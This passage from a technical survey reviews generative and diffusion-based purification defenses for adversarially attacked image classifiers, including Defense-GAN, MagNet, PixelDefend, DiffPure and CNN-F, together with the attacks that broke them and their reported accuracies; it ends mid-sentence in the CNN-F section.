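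The projection P can still move the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier is linear, with weight vector w and a score margin of m for the correct label. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has length m/‖w‖ without the projection and m/‖Pw‖ with it. If w points in a random direction, ‖Pw‖ is about a quarter of ‖w‖, so the distance to the boundary grows fourfold, but if w lies in the subspace, the distance stays the same. The gain depends on how much of the classifier's sensitivity is in directions off the manifold, which only an experiment can determine.

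### Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator G turns a short random vector z into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. Samangouei and colleagues trained a GAN on clean images and used its generator as follows:

1. Draw 10 random latent vectors.
2. From each, take 200 steps of gradient descent on the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖² between the generated image and the input.
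3. Keep the reconstruction closest to the input and classify it.

The restarts matter because the search often gets stuck. One classifier labeled 64.4% of clean MNIST digits correctly with 100 steps from a single start, and 97.5% with 20 starts. Reconstructing an image with 200 steps and 10 starts took about 0.7 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

The number of steps also affects accuracy. The table gives results with 10 starts for a classifier trained on original images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. The black-box attack takes one gradient step on a substitute network, with an L∞ bound of 0.3.

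| Steps | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 39.1% |
| 200 | 97.1% | 91.6% | 83.7% | 45.9% |
| 400 | 98.1% | 93.1% | 85.6% | 47.5% |
| 1,600 | 99.7% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 49.5% |

At the standard 200 steps, imperfect reconstruction lowers accuracy by at least 2.6 percentage points on clean digits and 7.6 on clean clothing, compared with the longest search. But on MNIST, accuracy under attack falls again after 400 steps. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a longer search reproduces part of the perturbation along with the digit. The projection's imprecision therefore helps it defend against attacks but also reduces accuracy on clean images.

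In 2018, the team reported accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9% on MNIST across four classifiers and three white-box attacks. Without the defense, the classifiers were at most 33.1% accurate under the same attacks. For labeling faces as male or female, accuracy with the defense was 74.7% to 92.8%.

These results contain several signs of gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST, one classifier kept 87.9% accuracy under the white-box version of the one-step attack, but only 58.6% and 47.9% under two black-box versions with the same bound, even though black-box attacks should have been weaker. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation but sets no limit on its size, still failed on more than nine in ten digits. Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the search had broken the gradients.

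Samangouei and colleagues had presented this difficulty as a strength, arguing that an attacker must propagate gradients through all the steps and that more steps make the defense more robust. Accuracy under white-box attack rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200, but longer searches also improve accuracy on clean images, which could account for much of the rise.

A search that converges would in fact leave a usable gradient, because the input x enters every step. If the reconstruction is close to x, implicit differentiation gives

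$$\frac{dG(z^*)}{dx} \approx J\,(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\Big|_{z^*}$$

which is the projection onto the directions in which the manifold extends at that point, the counterpart of P in the flat example. It removes the part of the classifier's gradient that points off the manifold and keeps the rest. A search of 200 steps often stops short of convergence, however, and a small change to x can change which of the 10 starts wins.

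### Adversarial images on the manifold

Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if the projection were perfect. They searched for an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs by minimizing

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search began at the latent vector whose image was closest to the clean digit and took less than a minute per digit. It always succeeded. Adversarial images therefore exist on the manifold that the generator describes, and a perfect projector would return them unchanged.

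The perturbations had an average L2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would have moved the boundary farther away, but by a factor of at most about 1.5. In the flat example, that factor would mean that about two-thirds of the length of w lies along the manifold. The true gain may be smaller, because the attacker can submit any image whose nearest generated image has a wrong label, not just G(z) itself.

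An attacker who does not have to start from a given photograph has even more freedom. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that adversarial images made from scratch by a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN, because they contain no separate perturbation to remove.

The real Defense-GAN resisted Athalye and colleagues' images, though, because its search returned slightly different images, which the classifier labeled correctly. They then used BPDA to substitute for the search's gradient and reduced accuracy to 55%. They left breaking the defense completely as an open problem.

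### Searching for pairs of latent codes

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, approached the problem from the other end. Suppose a defense rejects any image farther than η from its reconstruction. If a clean image x and a perturbed image x′ at most ε away both pass, with reconstructions G(z) and G(z′), the triangle inequality gives

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\| \le \|G(z) - x\| + \|x - x'\| + \|x' - G(z')\| \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

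Every successful attack therefore leaves a trace on the manifold: two generated images within 2η + ε of each other that the classifier C treats differently. The attacker can look for such pairs directly by solving

$$\max_{z,\,z'}\; L\big(C(G(z)),\,C(G(z'))\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|G(z) - G(z')\| \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

This search never runs the projection, so it needs no gradient through it. It optimizes the latent codes directly, which the projection would normally have to find. The generator computes two images from these codes, in one pass each, and the classifier scores both. Gradients pass back through these two static networks, however many steps the defense takes to classify a photograph.

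The maximum also limits what any attack could achieve, even if the projection is poor, as long as the reconstructions stay within η. But a pair does not by itself give an attack on a photograph, because with η = 1 and ε = 1.5 the two generated images may be 3.5 apart, and neither has to resemble a real test image. On faces, 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, and the classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of those. None of them changed the label of the complete defense, again because its projection was imperfect.

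To break Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues fixed a test image and searched for a single latent code whose generated image was close to it. To allow for the projection's errors, they added random noise of length σ to the generated image at each step and averaged the loss over 100 draws. This let them find images that stayed misclassified when the projection landed nearby. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% for the version Athalye and colleagues had attacked, whose projection took 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts. For the original version with 200 steps, whose reconstructions vary more, they tried several values of σ for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

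Both attacks allowed perturbations of up to 4.0 in L2 norm. That is large for MNIST, where tests commonly use a bound of 1.5. In Schott and colleagues' study, perturbations of 2.3 made many digits look ambiguous. The results refute the claim of more than 90% accuracy against perturbations of unlimited size, but they do not measure robust accuracy at 1.5. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes this kind of latent search as having broken an earlier defense.

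Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs for adversarial training. The resulting classifier is static and needs no projection at test time. Under PGD with an L2 bound of 1.5, it kept 96.26% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 89.93% for Mądry and colleagues' training method. This result should be checked with gradient-free attacks, because raising the bound to 2.5 lowered accuracy by only about one point.

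### Projection in one pass

MagNet replaces the search with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it in a single pass. Some act as detectors, which reject an image if they reconstruct it poorly or if reconstruction changes the classifier's output too much. Another, the reformer, reconstructs the image before the classifier labels it.

Meng and Chen acknowledged that this does not stop a white-box attacker, who can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one larger network. In their test, such an attack fooled the reformer every time. They proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random. They reported 80% accuracy with this method against an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters.

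In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked MagNet without knowing its parameters, which it hid by selecting autoencoders at random. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for perturbations that fooled all of them. These perturbations transferred to the defender's autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, showing that independently trained autoencoders shared the same weaknesses.

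The same study tested APE-GAN, whose generator takes a perturbed image and returns a cleaned one. An ordinary gradient attack through the generator succeeded every time. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away. The generator had therefore amplified the perturbation, whereas the manifold argument predicts that it would reduce it.

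The average perturbation lengths show how far these defenses moved the boundary. The rows use different classifiers, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. For MagNet and APE-GAN, the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which usually takes a larger perturbation than producing any wrong label.

| Defense | Images | L2 length without defense | L2 length with defense |
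|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Defense-GAN with a perfect projection | MNIST | 1.45 | 2.1 |

The increases range from 6% to 67%, and all the lengths are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that works. Defense-GAN's 2,000 gradient steps per image were meant to approximate the projection in the last row. The gain from that projection is in the same range as the gains from autoencoders that run once.

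### Purifying one pixel value at a time

PixelDefend, Song and colleagues' defense, makes an image more probable under PixelCNN while keeping it close to the input. PixelCNN predicts each color value from the values before it, row by row. PixelDefend cleans the values in the same order, replacing each with the level within a fixed distance of the input to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, given the values already cleaned. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 sequential choices. Song and colleagues used this greedy procedure because finding the most probable image within the allowed distance is computationally intractable.

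Their best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of their attacks was 70%, up from 32%. With an ordinary classifier at ε = 8/255, they claimed 46%. They considered an attack through the whole purifier impractical because of the computation required and vanishing gradients. Picking the most likely level also makes the output change only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

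BPDA works without unrolling the purifier or differentiating its choices. Athalye and colleagues used it in 2018 to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one of the compression-based purifiers also collapsed under BPDA.

### Autoencoders on hidden layers

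In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) moved the projection inside the classifier. They argued that the manifold is flatter in the later layers of a network, so activity that lies off it is easier to detect. Their network adds noise to a hidden layer's activity h, passes it through a small autoencoder, and sends the result to the next layer.

The autoencoder learns to remove the noise. For small noise of variance σ², the best possible denoiser r satisfies

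$$r(h) - h \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla_h \log p(h)$$

so one pass acts like one gradient step toward more probable activity. This holds near the training data but can fail farther away, where the denoiser has seen few examples. Lamb and colleagues therefore also trained the autoencoder to recover clean activity from adversarially perturbed images. They trained the whole network adversarially, so their method no longer relies on clean images alone to define the manifold.

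The gains over adversarial training were small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a one-step attack with ε = 0.03 rose from 79.34% to 81.80%. An autoencoder applied to the pixels instead of the hidden layers reached 79.77%, which supports the choice of hidden layers. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.1 rose from 96.98% to 98.09%.

A weak baseline may account for some of the difference. On MNIST under a one-step attack, the autoencoders raised accuracy from 96.36% to 97.97%. But Lamb and colleagues found that changing only the activation function in ordinary adversarial training raised it to 99.2%, and they concluded that their own and earlier baselines had been too weak.

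### From digits to photographs

Samangouei and colleagues warned that the defense depends on a GAN that can represent the data well, and they did not claim robustness on CIFAR-10. Digits suit the defense because they are a few strokes on a black background, so a generator can reproduce nearly everything that matters for the label. Losses were larger on clothing. In photographs, fur, foliage and background vary in many more ways, and a reconstruction that misses them may lose the features the classifier uses.

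The margins are also narrower for photographs. Carlini and Wagner could change an undefended classifier's label with an average perturbation of 1.64 on MNIST, but needed only 0.30 on CIFAR-10. A generator can make errors larger than this and still preserve the label of a clean photograph, because its errors are not chosen to fool the classifier. But to erase an attack, it must reproduce the photograph's natural detail while leaving out a much smaller perturbation. A more expressive generator reproduces more of the detail but also gives an attacker more adversarial images on the manifold to choose from.

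A poor generator does not solve this problem, because it requires a larger η, and the limit 2η + ε then allows pairs of images that are far apart. Jalal and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it depends on a good generative model. PixelDefend avoids large reconstruction errors on photographs by restricting how far each pixel value can move, but this restriction also keeps its output close to the attacker's image.

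## Purification with energy-based and diffusion models

Energy-based and diffusion models start from the input's own pixels and change them step by step toward images to which the model assigns higher probability, whereas a GAN has to redraw the image from a short code. In 2021 and 2022, researchers reported accuracies near 70% on CIFAR-10 for two such purifiers, without adversarial training. Later attacks reduced those accuracies to between 33% and 47%.

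### Energies, scores and Langevin sampling

An energy-based model is a network U that gives each image a single number, its energy. Low energy means high probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-U(x)}\,dx$$

Z is a sum over all possible images, so nobody can compute it, but purification doesn't require it because Z is the same for every image and drops out of the gradient, ∇ log p(x) = −∇U(x). This gradient, called the score, gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest.

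Langevin sampling uses the score for a random walk through image space:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \eta z_k$$

Here η sets the step size and z_k is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term lowers the energy, while the noise keeps the walk from settling in the nearest local minimum. Training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images that the same walk produces.

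After enough steps, the end point of the walk no longer depends on the starting image, so both the perturbation and the original photograph are lost. A purifier therefore has to stop while the object is still recognizable, when some effect of the perturbation may remain.

### Ten updates on ten noisy copies

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, kept the walk very short. They used a network s that estimates the score directly, and added noise only once, at the start:

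$$x_0 = x + \xi, \quad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.25^2 I), \qquad x_i = x_{i-1} + \alpha_{i-1}\, s(x_{i-1}), \quad i = 1,\dots,10$$

The step size α adapts to the image. The starting noise has a standard deviation of about 64 levels out of 255 and is meant to be much larger than the perturbation, so that purification removes both. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an L2 norm of about 13.9, while a perturbation within ε = 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. The system purifies ten noisy copies of the input, averages the classifier's probabilities over them and picks the label with the highest average.

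Each update needs two passes through the score network, one of them to choose the step size, for a total of 200 passes per image. Croce and colleagues measured inference as taking 176 times as long as with the classifier alone.

In 2021, Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% accuracy for their purifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their strongest attack was PGD with EOT and BPDA, which treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. This approximation was unnecessary because the purifier makes only ten updates, each a forward pass through a differentiable network, so an attacker can unroll them and compute the real gradients. In 2022, Croce and colleagues did this with ten steps of APGD, averaging the gradients over 200 draws of the starting noise. On 1,000 images, accuracy fell from 86.9% without an attack to 33.7%.

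A later comparison in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It lists the defense at 33.48% under PGD with EOT but at 59.53% under AutoAttack, so the standard AutoAttack evaluation alone would have overstated its robustness by about 26 percentage points.

The static classifier behind the purifier had 0% accuracy, so the ten updates may well have moved the decision boundary for some images. The number of such images is uncertain because an attack of ten APGD steps is short. Even at 33.7%, the defense was much less accurate than Rebuffi and colleagues' best static network from 2021, which reached 66.56% in a single pass after training with extra data.

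### A walk of 1,500 steps

By contrast, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021), in *Stochastic Security*, ran 1,500 Langevin steps, adding fresh noise at each. They averaged the classifier's output over 150 purified copies of each image and reported 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, also under BPDA with EOT.

When Du and colleagues, a team that includes Hill, removed the memory limit with checkpointing, they met a second obstacle. The Jacobian of one Langevin step is

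$$J_k = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_k)$$

Many networks use piecewise-linear activation functions, so the gradient of U is constant within each piece, the second derivative ∇²U is zero almost everywhere, and every J_k is the identity. The exact gradient through 1,500 steps is therefore the same as BPDA's crude substitute, and it doesn't show how the walk changes a perturbation.

This is why Du and colleagues used a version with smooth activations to measure the 6.08% with the exact gradient. Under BPDA, that version's accuracy was close to the original's (49.8% compared with 53.5%), so the original's robustness probably also came mostly from missing gradients.

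The longer loop therefore kept less accuracy than the ten-step one. The two purifiers use different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of loop length, but it does not support the idea that more iterations make a purifier more robust.

### Adding noise for a chosen time

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many different levels, from faint grain to pure static. To purify an image, the defender picks a time t\*, jumps to the noise level of that time, and runs the model back to zero:

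$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,n$$

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,n_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z_t$$

The fixed numbers α_t set how much of the image each step of added noise preserves, and ᾱ_t is their product up to time t. The network n_θ predicts the noise in x_t. Dividing this prediction by −√(1−ᾱ_t) gives an estimate of the score, so each reverse step resembles a Langevin step, with the noise level falling from step to step. A static classifier then labels x₀. The step-by-step version of this process is called a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). A continuous version describes the same process with a stochastic differential equation and solves it numerically.

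The choice of t\* decides how much of the attack and how much of the photograph survive. Suppose a clean image and its perturbed copy are a distance d apart, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. The two clouds of noisy images overlap, and the perturbation can change the probability of any later outcome, including a wrong label, by at most

$$2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1$$

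where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1 and σ = 0.25, this limit is 95%, which is hardly a limit. With σ = 1 it is 38%, but noise of that size covers the whole range from black to white.

Too much noise can make the reverse process return a plausible image of the wrong class, which Nguyen and colleagues call purification error. Their illustration has two peaks, at −1 and +1, like the prototypes of the number purifier. If the reverse process moves a number to the nearer peak, a clean input at +1 ends at −1 whenever the noise takes it below 0. This happens 2.3% of the time at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 1.

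### DiffPure and the adjoint gradient

Nie and colleagues proposed this kind of purifier, which they called DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). With an ordinary classifier and the continuous version of the diffusion model, they reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, higher than Rebuffi and colleagues' static network achieved under the same bound.

That figure came from AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method, which recovers the images along the purification path by solving the equation in the opposite direction, starting from the final image. With its random draws held fixed, a diffusion purifier shrinks differences between nearby images. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured a cloud of images shrinking from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Running the process in the opposite direction enlarges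 differences, including the solver's errors, so the recovered images drift away from the real path and the attacker computes Jacobians for images the purifier never produced.

Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced AutoAttack with PGD and EOT and obtained 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) reported the figure as 45.83%. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88%, but Du and colleagues later found a problem with how it counted successes.

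### What the full-gradient attack left

MEFA, a framework from Du and colleagues, saves the random numbers of each purification run along with its checkpoints. Recomputing a step therefore produces the same image, and the resulting gradients match those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

MEFA then tests the finished perturbation by sending the image through the purifier 50 more times, with new random draws, and using the average output. *DiffAttack* instead counted an attack as successful at the first wrong label. When Du and colleagues ran its attack on DiffPure and tested the perturbations with 50 draws, accuracy was 61.57%.

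With exact gradients, accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images fell to 42.75% for DiffPure and 35.29% for a DDPM purifier. Under BPDA, the same purifiers had kept 86.08% and 76.47%, so the identity function approximates a diffusion process very poorly when computing gradients. Another team's paper, *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), lists 42.20% for DiffPure with a larger classifier, also with exact gradients.

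On ImageNet, where perturbations are usually bounded by 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with published figures of 40.93% and 44.39%. Those tests used only 100 images, so sampling alone gives a standard error of four to five percentage points.

Averaging over draws strengthens whichever label most draws already give, so it does not always help the defender. Under the L∞ attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 45.69% with one draw to 42.75% with 50. Under PGD with an L2 bound of 0.5, where most draws were right, accuracy rose from 70.00% to 77.65%.

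The L2 result makes the stronger case for purification. In Chen and colleagues' tests of their diffusion classifier, a static network adversarially trained for the L∞ bound kept 69.73% accuracy at the same L2 bound. The two results come from different images and attacks, but a purifier that has never trained on any attack can't overfit to a particular bound.

The protection a diffusion model gives depends on its training images. Du and colleagues replaced the DDPM's training set with photographs of food. With this purifier, the classifier labeled 82.75% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 7.65% under attack. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, accuracy under attack was 37.89%, about the same as with one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A model trained on unrelated photographs can evidently remove the noise it adds well enough to preserve most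 clean accuracy without giving much protection.

### Robustness with the random draws fixed

Even an attacker with exact gradients must guess which random numbers the purifier will draw next. Liu and Wei measured how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, they found that purification increased the average L2 distance between perturbed images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. The model erases detail and adds new detail that depends mostly on its random draws, rather than recovering the original image. Changing the draws produced about 170 times as much variance in the output as changing the input within the attacker's range.

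They then gave the attacker access to the random draws used in purification. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so those figures are probably further above the true robust accuracy than the CIFAR-10 figures are.

| Attacker's knowledge of the draws | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, no averaging | 71.9% | 63.7% |
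| Unknown, averaged with EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Known, and the same at test time | 23.7% | 29.5% |

According to Liu and Wei, Yiming Liu and colleagues independently ran a similar test on DiffPure and found 16.8%.

The robustness that remains when the random draws are fixed comes from compression. Liu and Wei measured how much the purifier shrinks small random differences between images, and found that accuracy closely tracked this measure. With 10 noise steps, differences shrank to 55% of their size and accuracy was 0.1%. With 150 steps, they shrank to 20% and accuracy was 35.3%. The same was true across three ways of running the reverse process. At 100 steps, the one that compressed least had 10.9% accuracy and the one that compressed most had 34.9%.

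If every perturbation shrank as much as random noise, an attack at 8/255 would be below 2/255 when it reached the classifier at 100 steps. But an attacker can choose perturbations that shrink less. Liu and Wei find that the compression acts mainly on changes that lead off the manifold of natural images and largely preserves changes along it, as a projection onto a flat manifold would.

*Keep It Real* offers another explanation, that realistic output protects the classifier. Its compression-based purifiers use no randomness. On ImageNet at 4/255, making one purifier's output more realistic raised accuracy from 16.30% to 34.50% under the strongest of several attacks. Realism may therefore help compression-based purifiers, but among diffusion purifiers, Liu and Wei found no consistent relation between robustness and how closely the purified images matched the distribution of clean ones.

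### Is the rest only masking?

Liu and Wei call the fixed-draw accuracy the genuine part and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because it is optimized against an average of many purifiers and then tested on one particular draw. The measurements support this description. The average cosine similarity was only 0.08 between perturbations made for two different sets of draws, and 0.17 between EOT perturbations and the best perturbation for a given set.

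The standard assumption is that the attacker cannot predict the purifier's random draws, and the prediction averaged over those draws is a classifier with its own boundary. A linear example shows how much this boundary can differ from the boundary for a single draw. Suppose the correct label's margin under draw r and perturbation δ is m − w_r · δ, where every w_r has length 1 and is the sum of a part c shared by all draws and a part that averages to zero. An attacker who knows r can erase the margin with a perturbation of length m. Erasing the average margin takes a perturbation of length at least m/‖c‖, because only c remains after averaging. If the cosine similarity between different w_r is 0.08, ‖c‖ is about 0.28, and the boundary of the averaged classifier is about 3.5 times as far away. This gain is real as long as the defender keeps drawing fresh random numbers, but a purifier that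 runs with a known seed loses all of it.

The same example suggests that the EOT attack was weaker than it could have been. A perturbation exactly along c would have a cosine similarity of 0.28 with each w_r, but the measured value was 0.17. Liu and Wei expect an attack with many more draws to lower accuracy further. Du and colleagues' result supports this, since their attack also did not know the draws, yet it left a DDPM purifier with 35.29% accuracy, much closer to 23.7% than to 59.3%. The two purifiers differ, so the comparison is rough, but a large part of the apparent protection from randomness was due to the weakness of the attack.

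### Purifiers from 2023 to 2026

After their attack on DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that repeats the diffusion process eight times. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, accuracy with this purifier is 55.82% under PGD with EOT. *Keep It Real* objects that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't develop an attack for the new design.

Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, NADD, adds much more noise than DiffPure and limits purification error by steering the image during the early reverse steps. Each of these steps pulls the image toward the input plus a random vector, whose length is kept between two limits so that the target is close to the input but not equal to it. The steering stops before the final steps. When it continued to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the photograph.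 NADD needs at most 38 time steps, so its exact gradients fit in memory and it purifies an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight runs.

Nguyen and colleagues claim 59.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They say they do not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they conjecture that more noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model". That description fits an effect on the attacker's calculations at least as well as it fits a shift in the decision boundary. A test with fixed random draws would distinguish between these explanations. They leave for future work any attacks tailored to the added noise and the steering.

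Dou and colleagues use a model that hides parts of an image and reconstructs them from the visible parts. Perturbations make these reconstructions worse, so their purifier repeatedly adjusts the input to lower the reconstruction error:

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x))\big)$$

With a masked diffusion model, it kept 50.57%. Adding a classification loss to the model's training raised this to 62.13%, the highest figure for a purifier in the comparison under PGD with EOT. *ADBM*'s purifier, also a fine-tuned diffusion model, kept 47.70%.

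The gradients that Dou and colleagues describe as exact are little help to an attacker here, because the update uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Apart from the clipping, each step's Jacobian is therefore the identity, and the attack amounts to BPDA with the identity function, the substitute that left DiffPure with 86.08%. Replacing the sign with a smooth function in the backward pass would be a more demanding test.

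The next table collects the L∞ results. "Draws" means the number of random runs the attacker averages at each step.

| Purifier | Images | Bound | Earlier figure | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, 10 updates | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 8/255 | 69.71% | Croce and colleagues: APGD, 200 draws | 33.7% |
| Hill and colleagues, 1,500 steps, smooth version | CIFAR-10, 510 | 8/255 | 54.9% (original version) | Du and colleagues: APGD, 20 draws | 6.08% |
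| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 510 | 8/255 | 70.64% | Same | 42.75% |
| DDPM purifier | CIFAR-10, 510 | 8/255 | 54.69% | Same | 35.29% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 100 | 4/255 | 40.93% | Du and colleagues: PGD, 20 draws | 22% |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 100 | 4/255 | 44.39% | Same | 34% |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 512 | 8/255 | None | Nguyen and colleagues: PGD, 20 draws | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, 512 | 8/255 | None | Dou and colleagues: PGD, 20 draws | 62.13% |

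The defenses' own designers reported the figures in the last two rows, just as DiffPure's designers originally reported its 70.64%. Both figures are below the 73.71% of the best static network on the 2025 leaderboard. Dou and colleagues also report 75.83% under AutoAttack, which would put their purifier slightly ahead, but they note that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. Since every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, the lower figure of 62.13% is the one to compare with the static network's.

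### The version with a proof

Randomized smoothing is a noise-based defense that can be evaluated without an attack. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Denoised smoothing passes the noisy copies through a denoiser first, so that an ordinary classifier can handle them. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser, and Liu and Wei describe the resulting certified robustness as non-trivial.

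If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p > 1/2, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in L2 norm can change the vote. The argument compares the denoiser and classifier with the worst system that could produce the same p. For that system, the copies with the winning label fill everything on one side of a flat boundary at distance R. Shifting the image by less than R leaves more than half of the noise cloud on the correct side, and every other system does at least as well. The proof makes no assumption about the denoiser or its gradients, so masking cannot affect it.

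With σ = 0.25, certifying the usual L2 bound of 0.5 requires p = 97.7%. The L∞ bound of 8/255 is much harder to certify because it allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence would be only 0.95. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.74 requires p = 99.975%, and the noise has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white.

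The theorem also covers Yoon and colleagues' purifier if the prediction is decided by a vote over enough noisy copies of the image, because the purifier starts by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and the proof doesn't depend on what happens after that. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the decision boundary is therefore provably some L2 distance from the image, regardless of the attacker's gradients.

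## CNN-F: a convolutional network with generative feedback

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) describes CNN-F, a classifier that uses its own predicted label to reconstruct features. The network predicts a label, generates the features that an image with this label should have, mixes them with the features it computed from the input, and classifies the mixture. A diffusion purifier, by contrast, cleans an image before the classifier processes it, so the predicted label has no influence on the cleaning. A workshop paper, *Brain-Inspired Robust Vision Using Convolutional Neural Networks with Feedback* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), presented an earlier version of CNN-F. The design draws on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain's feedback connections carry predictions of activity at earlier stages.

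### Running a classifier in reverse

The feedback comes from the deconvolutional generative model (DGM), which Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model*. They looked for a process of image generation whose inference procedure would be an ordinary convolutional network. Generation starts from a label and works down through the layers, using the classifier's own weights in transposed form:

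$$g(\ell-1) = W(\ell)^{\top}\big(z(\ell)\odot g(\ell)\big)$$

Here g(ℓ) is the generated activity at layer ℓ, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays element by element. The latent variables z(ℓ) are binary switches, one for each unit.

The switches supply information that a classifier discards as it processes an image. The classifier's rectified linear units (ReLUs) set negative values to zero, and its max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region. One set of switches records which units were active, and the other records where in each region the largest value was. In the generative model, a unit with bias b and generated activity g has its switch on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−bg)). The model produces the final image by adding Gaussian noise to g(0), the generated activity at the lowest layer.

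The DGM's designers wanted a classifier that could learn from few labels, and they cautioned that the model may not generate good-looking images. Their caution matters for CNN-F because the usual argument for generative classifiers assumes an accurate generative model.

### Self-consistency

CNN-F applies the model to features h, the activity after the first k layers, rather than to pixels. A label ŷ, a set of switches ẑ and features ĥ are self-consistent if each is the most probable value given the other two:

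$$\hat y = \arg\max_y p(y|\hat h,\hat z), \qquad \hat h = \arg\max_h p(h|\hat y,\hat z), \qquad \hat z = \arg\max_z p(z|\hat h,\hat y)$$

These conditions alone would allow an answer unrelated to the input image, so Huang and colleagues also require ĥ to be close to the image's features h. They expect an easy image to meet all the conditions after one pass and a perturbed one to need several iterations. However, the definition doesn't exclude wrong labels, so if an attacker finds an image whose features, switches and wrong label are all consistent with each other, the network has no inconsistency to correct.

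To find the most probable switches, CNN-F replaces the classifier's two nonlinear operations with versions that also depend on the sign of the feedback g:

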